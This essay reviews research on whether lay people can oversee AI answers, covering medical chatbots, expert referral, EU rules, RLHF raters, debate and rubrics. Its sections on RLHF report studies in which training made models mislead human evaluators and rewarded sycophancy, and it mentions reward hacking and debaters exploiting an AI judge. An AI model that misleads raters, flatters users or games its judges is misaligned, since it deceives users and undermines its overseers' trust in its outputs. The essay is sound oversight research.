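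Most of these systems were specialised classifiers, and some of the losses may be limited to older studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect when it was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis of generative AI only, found losses again. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 effects where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52).

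Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and the studies differed in many other ways. The 171 effects are a small part of the evidence, and researchers who test the AI alone may be studying tasks it is good at.

There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes success to skill in drawing information out of the model and checking its answers for errors rather than passively adopting them. The difficulty also extends beyond lay people. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that combining a human with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone.

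The experiment on hedged medical answers by Kim, Liao and colleagues suggests that how a model presents its answers can decide whether a lay reviewer is of any use. Suppose people's rates of accepting right and wrong answers didn't change with the AI's accuracy. With unhedged answers, the AI would have to be right more than about 75% of the time to help people, but people would improve on the AI only if it was right less than about 74% of the time, so people using the AI would never do better than both the AI alone and people alone. In the group that saw first-person hedges, they would do better than both if the AI was right between about 57% and 84% of the time. These limits are rough, because people's acceptance rates would really shift as the AI's accuracy changed.

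### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a user with a medical question chooses what to tell the model and often has to pick among several suggestions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 UK adults did this. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

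Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all current in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge, and nobody in any group had a doctor to ask.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

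Part of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message included only some of the information the model needed. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

The rest of the loss happened when participants chose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything they listed came from the models, they kept about 68% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the incorrect ones, which gives a catch rate of 44%, a false-alarm rate of 32% and a sensitivity of only about 0.3.

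In one case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The first had no way of knowing that a slightly different message would have led the model to recommend emergency care. A few users did act as overseers, though. One steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and another seems to have held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later.

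The comparison makes the models look better than it should, because doctors wrote the scenarios and real patients rarely give such complete accounts. Participants were also only imagining an illness. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. Testing with simulated patients would not settle this, because when another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

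### Passing doubtful answers to an expert

A reviewer who can refer an answer to an expert doesn't have to correct it herself. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a lay reviewer flags 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. She refers 15 wrong answers and 95 right ones to the expert, and misses the other 35 wrong answers.

The expert therefore reads 110 answers instead of 1,000. About one in seven of them is wrong, compared with one in 20 of the full 1,000, so the expert finds errors almost three times as fast as by reading answers at random. If the expert is always right, the share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 3.5%. But the lay reviewer would have done harm on her own. If the questions were yes-or-no and she had reversed those 110 answers herself, she would have corrected 15 errors and introduced 95.

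Experts make mistakes too. If the expert is equally likely to be right about each referred answer, they must be right more than 86% of the time (95 out of 110) to correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones.

An organisation could also refer the model's least confident answers automatically, at little cost. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers with a sensitivity of about 1, compared with about 0.76 for the reviewer in this example. At that sensitivity, automatic referral would catch about 19 of the 50 errors for the same number of false alarms. The lay reviewer would still be useful if she noticed errors the model was confident about, such as an answer that gets her own situation wrong. The organisation could test this by comparing the errors each method catches.

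### Why rare errors are harder

If the model improves and the reviewer doesn't, her catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same but the work becomes much less productive.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Referrals per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 80 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 15 | 35 | 95 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 99 | 34 |

With 10 errors per 1,000 answers, the expert would have to judge about 97% of the referred answers correctly to avoid making things worse. An expert who kept finding nothing wrong might also begin to skim the referrals.

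In practice, the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate are unlikely to stay the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target object, and the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching a picture is different from reading an argument, but an approver who has accepted 300 good letters in a row has a similar reason to stop looking. She may also reasonably require stronger evidence before rejecting an answer, which would lower both rates.

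Rare errors also make it hard to know whether review works. An expert would have to grade about 1,000 answers from a 99% accurate model to find ten errors. Without test items with known answers, an organisation could pay for a useless check for years without knowing it.

### Many readers of the same text

One possible remedy is to add reviewers. If three people each object to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to 66% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones. Referring an answer only when at least two object would reduce those figures to 22% and 3%. Either rule separates right from wrong answers better than one reviewer can.

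But the calculation fails if the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose 30% of the model's wrong answers contain a flaw that any lay reader would spot, and the other 70% look right to all of them. Each reviewer still catches 30% of the wrong answers, but so does a panel of three or three hundred. ChatGPT-4o's answer with the wrong traffic law probably belongs to the second group.

A chatbot's millions of users would expose its visible mistakes but could miss the plausible ones. When the model repeats a plausible error to thousands of people, each of them reads it alone, and their acceptance should not be counted as thousands of separate confirmations.

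Reviewers are more independent if they have different information. One could read the model's answer, another could answer the question without seeing it, and a third could look up the statute. A second AI model may be less independent than it seems. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their automated meta-analysis with an AI agent from a different model family, but they acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors. They also checked a sample of 30 papers themselves at each stage. Finding no errors in 30 papers would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

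### What the law asks of overseers

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that, besides failing to catch errors, the policies create a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

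Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants, so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and to disregard or override that output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules usually don't cover an ordinary chatbot conversation.

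These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of the high-risk obligations. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products.

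Article 14 sets no minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could meet its requirements with a good manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button. The evidence gives little reason to think these would be enough. Participants in the mole study could override the AI, but they did so in the wrong cases. Knowing about automation bias may make people reject more answers without helping them choose which ones to reject. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a watchlist, the article also generally requires two people to verify a match separately. This protects better against one person's carelessness than against a resemblance that would fool anyone.

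Green's case is strongest when the algorithm outperforms its overseers, as in the hotel review experiment, and weaker when they outperform it, as in the bird experiment. Green's proposal would allow for this difference because it calls for evidence in each case.

People defend human oversight for reasons besides accuracy, such as accountability, since someone should be able to explain a decision and answer for it. But in the example with 50 errors, the reviewer would be held responsible for 35 errors she had little chance of catching. It would be fairer to hold the organisation responsible, because it chose the model, the reviewer and the number of answers she had to read.

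Contestability is a stronger reason to have a lay reviewer. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and to contest the outcome. Complaints can direct the reviewer to decisions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 40% of the people who received a wrong decision complain, compared with 5% of everyone else. About 68 people complain, and 20 of them received a wrong decision. To correct more decisions than she gets wrong, a reviewer who considered only these complaints would need a catch rate 2.4 times her false-alarm rate, compared with 19 times if she reviewed all 1,000 decisions. Complaints also bring new information. Relying on complaints works for a refused benefit, which the applicant notices, but not for bad advice that the user believes.

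Lay people also know things about themselves that no expert does. A patient may not be able to judge a diagnosis, but she knows whether the pain started before or after she changed her medication. In Bean and colleagues' study, this kind of knowledge often didn't reach the model. One improvement would be to have the model list the facts it relied on and prompt users to correct them, since users know these facts best.

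Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out using the AI alone. In those cases, the right comparison for a human-AI combination is a person working without AI, and most combinations do well on that comparison.

### When accepting the answer is right

A lay person who believes an AI over an expert may not be making a mistake if the AI is as good as the expert. AI may now be that good at forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar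 conclusion, on a separate benchmark, about people with exceptional forecasting records.

The difference between the professionals and the bots was too small to detect, so someone with no forecasting skill now has little reason to prefer a typical professional's forecast to that of the best bots, and even less to prefer her own. The lay people in Logg and colleagues' experiments who leaned towards the algorithm would be sensible to do so here. The result doesn't prove that professionals and bots are equally good, though, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

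However, the argument depends on the particular system. The best ten bots were as good as the experts, but a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A lay person usually doesn't know whether she is using one of the best systems. Forecasts also leave an unusually good record for judging a system, because every question gets a known answer and a score. Few legal or medical chatbots have such a record for the questions people ask them. Even an expert-level test score may not carry over to ordinary use. Bean and colleagues found that models that did well with a doctor's description did much worse with a patient's.

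An expert who is only as accurate as the AI is also still useful. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 82 questions in 100, and their shared answer will be right about 99% of the time. On the other 18, each will be right half the time, so a lay person can't tell which to believe, but she can see that they disagree and delay the decision or ask a third adviser. If she always sides with the AI, she makes no use of the disagreement and is right 90% of the time overall.

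A lay reviewer who accepts every answer catches none of the model's errors, even if accepting them is sensible. An organisation with good evidence that its model outperforms its lay reviewers should therefore not count their approval as a safeguard. It would do better to have experts grade a random sample of the model's answers, and to have lay staff confirm the facts of each case and deal with complaints.

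## What lay raters teach a model, and whether assistance improves their judgement

Developers usually train models on raters' judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. Then the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters at this stage because paying people to judge every practice answer would cost too much.

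### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reward models usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters see 100 pairs, each with a fluent wrong answer and a plainly written right one, and they choose the wrong one 60 times. The best-fitting scores are higher for the wrong answers by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. The reward model has no information showing that these answers were wrong.

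During the final training, developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from how it wrote before. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of a fluent wrong answer by 1.5^(1/β). If the chatbot originally gave such an answer 20% of the time, the share rises to 27% with a strong penalty (β = 1), 65% with β = 0.2, and 94% with β = 0.1.

By the same arithmetic, if the raters had chosen the right answer 60% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would have cut the share of wrong answers to under 1%. Such raters can therefore teach a model well, although they would make poor approvers. The lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' medical study had a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5. On the usual assumptions, if shown one accurate and one inaccurate answer, they would pick the accurate one about 64% of the time.

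But an average of 64% can include kinds of mistake that fool most readers, such as the wrong traffic law in ChatGPT-4o's answer, and training would reinforce those mistakes. Adding raters wouldn't help, because most of the new ones would be fooled too. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters work under shared conditions, so they may share biases that such checks don't remove.

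Length is one surface feature that models have learned to favour in training. In *A Long Way To Go* (2023), reward scores rose strongly with the length of an answer, and training on those scores consistently made a model's answers longer.

### Training for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. They trained two small models, both now long out of date, to answer questions about stories and to write programs. People judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the story answers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage but had only three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program.

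People approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In one of the two story experiments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%.

But the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. In 86 to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the story. They re-ran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original study shows how strong that incentive is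 in normal practice.

The correction makes the study more useful for understanding lay raters. A reward model that can't see the story can only reward an argument for sounding right, and a rater who doesn't know the subject is in much the same position. Once the reward model could see the story, training rewarded correct answers, but it is much harder to give a lay rater the medical education they lack.

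### Rewarding agreement

Some ratings come from users, who judge replies about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how users respond to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them too much. The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

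In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 US adults discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across all three experiments (2,405 participants), people rated agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also said they were more likely to return to the agreeing source with similar questions (13% more likely in the live chat).

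In one experiment, some participants read that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from another person, who was not described as an expert. Participants thought less of the replies labelled as AI, but a reply that agreed with them swayed their judgement just as much under either label. The distrust of AI found in many vignette studies therefore did not protect participants from being swayed in this experiment.

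Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, and they had no neutral reply for comparison. In the real conflicts, nobody could say who was right. But other evidence supports what the ratings suggest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing training data in which people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews work in which some kinds of sycophancy grew stronger after training on preferences. So a developer who wants honest advice from a model can't rely only on which advice users say they liked.

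### A test for assistance

An AI system may be able to help lay raters judge answers they don't know enough to judge alone. In 2021, Cotra proposed a test of this, now called sandwiching. The researcher picks a model that knows more about a subject than the lay participants but less than experts. The participants supervise the model with some form of assistance but no expert help. Experts then judge the result. If it is as good as their own work, the assistance has made up for what the participants didn't know.

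In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version on two sets of hard questions. Participants' only help was an imperfect chatbot, which they could question before deciding what to believe. Bowman and colleagues report that this worked imperfectly but surprisingly well.

Sandwiching needs experts who know the right answers, but developers most want the assistance for questions that no expert can yet settle. A method that passes the test may still fail on those questions, though one that fails the test is unlikely to do better on them.

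### Two models before a lay judge

The best-studied form of assistance is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the hope that each debater will attack a particular flaw in the other's case until the dispute comes down to a point simple enough for the judge to settle. In the traffic ticket case, one model might claim that the section covers obstruction and the other might quote the section, so the reader would only have to compare the claim with the quoted text.

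In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made judges into non-experts by hiding a science-fiction story from them. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story argued for three rounds over two possible answers to a question about it. A tool showed the judges which quotations matched the story word for word. For comparison, some judges were given a single model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

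*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States once restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners. The whole project had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

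| Study | What the models offered | Accuracy with one model | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments with verified quotations | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The figures before the arrows are for people without help. In Khan and colleagues' study, they come from a separate test in which people saw only the question and the answers. None of the studies offered the judge a human expert instead.

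Judges were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single model in all three studies, but their overall accuracy differed between studies. Khan and colleagues' judges came close to people who had read the story, who were at least 89% accurate. With 89% as the benchmark, debate closed as much as 97% of the gap between not knowing the story and knowing it, or 70% if the benchmark is perfect accuracy. These judges had weeks of practice, and the researchers had kept only 21 of the 30 they recruited, so ordinary users might not do as well.

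The gain in Carro and colleagues' study is harder to interpret. The debate group began below 50%, so people could have become more accurate just by giving up a false belief and guessing, which could account for about 9 of the 16 points. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 members, so its final 58% is not clearly better than chance. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further gain.

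Rahman and colleagues' results show why a single persuasive model is risky. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the model argued for a false one. Across all sessions with one model, judges had a catch rate of about 37% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of these sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

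### When debate is worth the trouble

A single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a much worse adviser than a real chatbot. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model that could read the story chose the right answer about 92% of the time. Someone who accepted its choice would have done at least as well as the judges who read debates. Debate makes most sense when there is reason to doubt that a model will give its honest best answer, or when the developer needs a training signal that doesn't depend on the model doing so.

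Khan and colleagues tested how more persuasive models affect the accuracy of AI judges by having the models write many arguments and keep the most persuasive. The judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more. If the same held for people, a developer could get truer answers by training models to win debates before lay judges, whereas training a lone adviser to win approval would make its answers less true.

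No one has shown this with lay judges, because none of the three studies used people's verdicts to train a model. Carro and colleagues summarise two experiments that trained models with debate. In one, training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). In the other, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses.

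Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a cheap model could replace a lay judge.

### Evidence or another adviser

A lay judge can face the same problem with two fluent models as with one, if all she can do is decide which sounds better. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it the model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would never know. To check how much the verified quotations mattered, they had an AI judge decide from quotations alone, from arguments alone or from both. It was most accurate with only the quotations, less accurate when the models' arguments were added, and least accurate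 with only the arguments.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people using an AI assistant to check facts in other AI output. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where a model had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance, and participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Developers most need an independent human opinion on these questions.

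*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from an assistant for reviewing debt lawsuits in which the defendant never responded. The reviewer has to confirm particular facts in the file, such as the last payment date or the debtor's address, and the assistant cites where it found them. With the assistant, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, needed over 25% less time, and made 48% fewer errors about addresses. A reviewer needs no legal training to check whether an address on a cited page matches the one in the claim, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

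The same distinction applies to AI critiques, in which a second model looks for faults in an answer. Suppose this critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. A lay rater who believes every objection has the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as the critic, so she adds nothing. Now suppose each objection quotes a line she can look up, and checking it lets her dismiss half of the mistaken objections while wrongly dismissing a tenth of the sound ones. Her catch rate falls to 72% and her false-alarm rate to 10%, so the ratio between them rises from 4 to 7.2. That is enough to improve on a model that is right five times out of six, which requires a ratio above 5. Believing every objection would have made that model's yes-or-no answers worse.

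Better models may make critiques more necessary and more useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models' answers were harder to criticise, but the models were also better at criticising.

Lay judges can still be misled when they can check the evidence. A quotation tool confirms that certain words are in the story, but not that they mean what a debater claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a model can steer a judge by how it frames evidence, even if all of it is true. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also calls hiding a story from the judge a poor substitute for a real gap in ability, because a person can often spot a contradiction about a story she hasn't read, but may be unable to follow a sophisticated falsehood at all. A patient could read a verified sentence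 from a medical journal and still not know whether it applies to her.

### Criteria written by experts

Experts can also help lay raters by writing a rubric in advance, which lists what a good answer must contain. The rubric for the traffic ticket might require the answer to name section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and the one for the HealthTap question might require the reply to mention a collapsed lung and a drainage tube. A lay rater could check these points reliably without knowing why they matter. During training, a model may write many answers to one question, and the same rubric would work for all of them.

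Developers can also have an AI model apply the rubric, which leaves the lay rater with little to do. *Rubricon* (2026) compared AI graders with human experts on over 3,400 judgements of whether a reply met an expert-written criterion. GPT-5 mini did best, and it gave the same verdict on 97.2% of the criteria when the researchers repeated the grading. This consistency does not show that its verdicts were accurate, because a grader can repeat the same mistake.

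A rubric's quality also depends on the expert's idea of what matters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business school cases each wrote rubrics for the same questions. On average, the rubrics had 10.7 items and any two differed by 3.6 items. On one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. An error that no item mentions would pass even if it were obvious to a specialist, so rubrics suit questions with predictable mistakes better than open-ended ones.

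Some qualities are hard to turn into a list of facts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ratings of emotional-support replies on three qualities it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The figures for pairs of lay raters use a slightly different statistic from the other figures, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

| Whose ratings | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
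|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater and another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| An AI judge (Qwen 3.8 Max) and expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another, but their average came closer to the experts' view, as one would expect if many of their errors cancelled out, and the AI judge came closer still. A developer training a model on the experts' standard would therefore have little reason to ask lay raters here. Whether a reply comforted someone is partly for that person to say, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologise.
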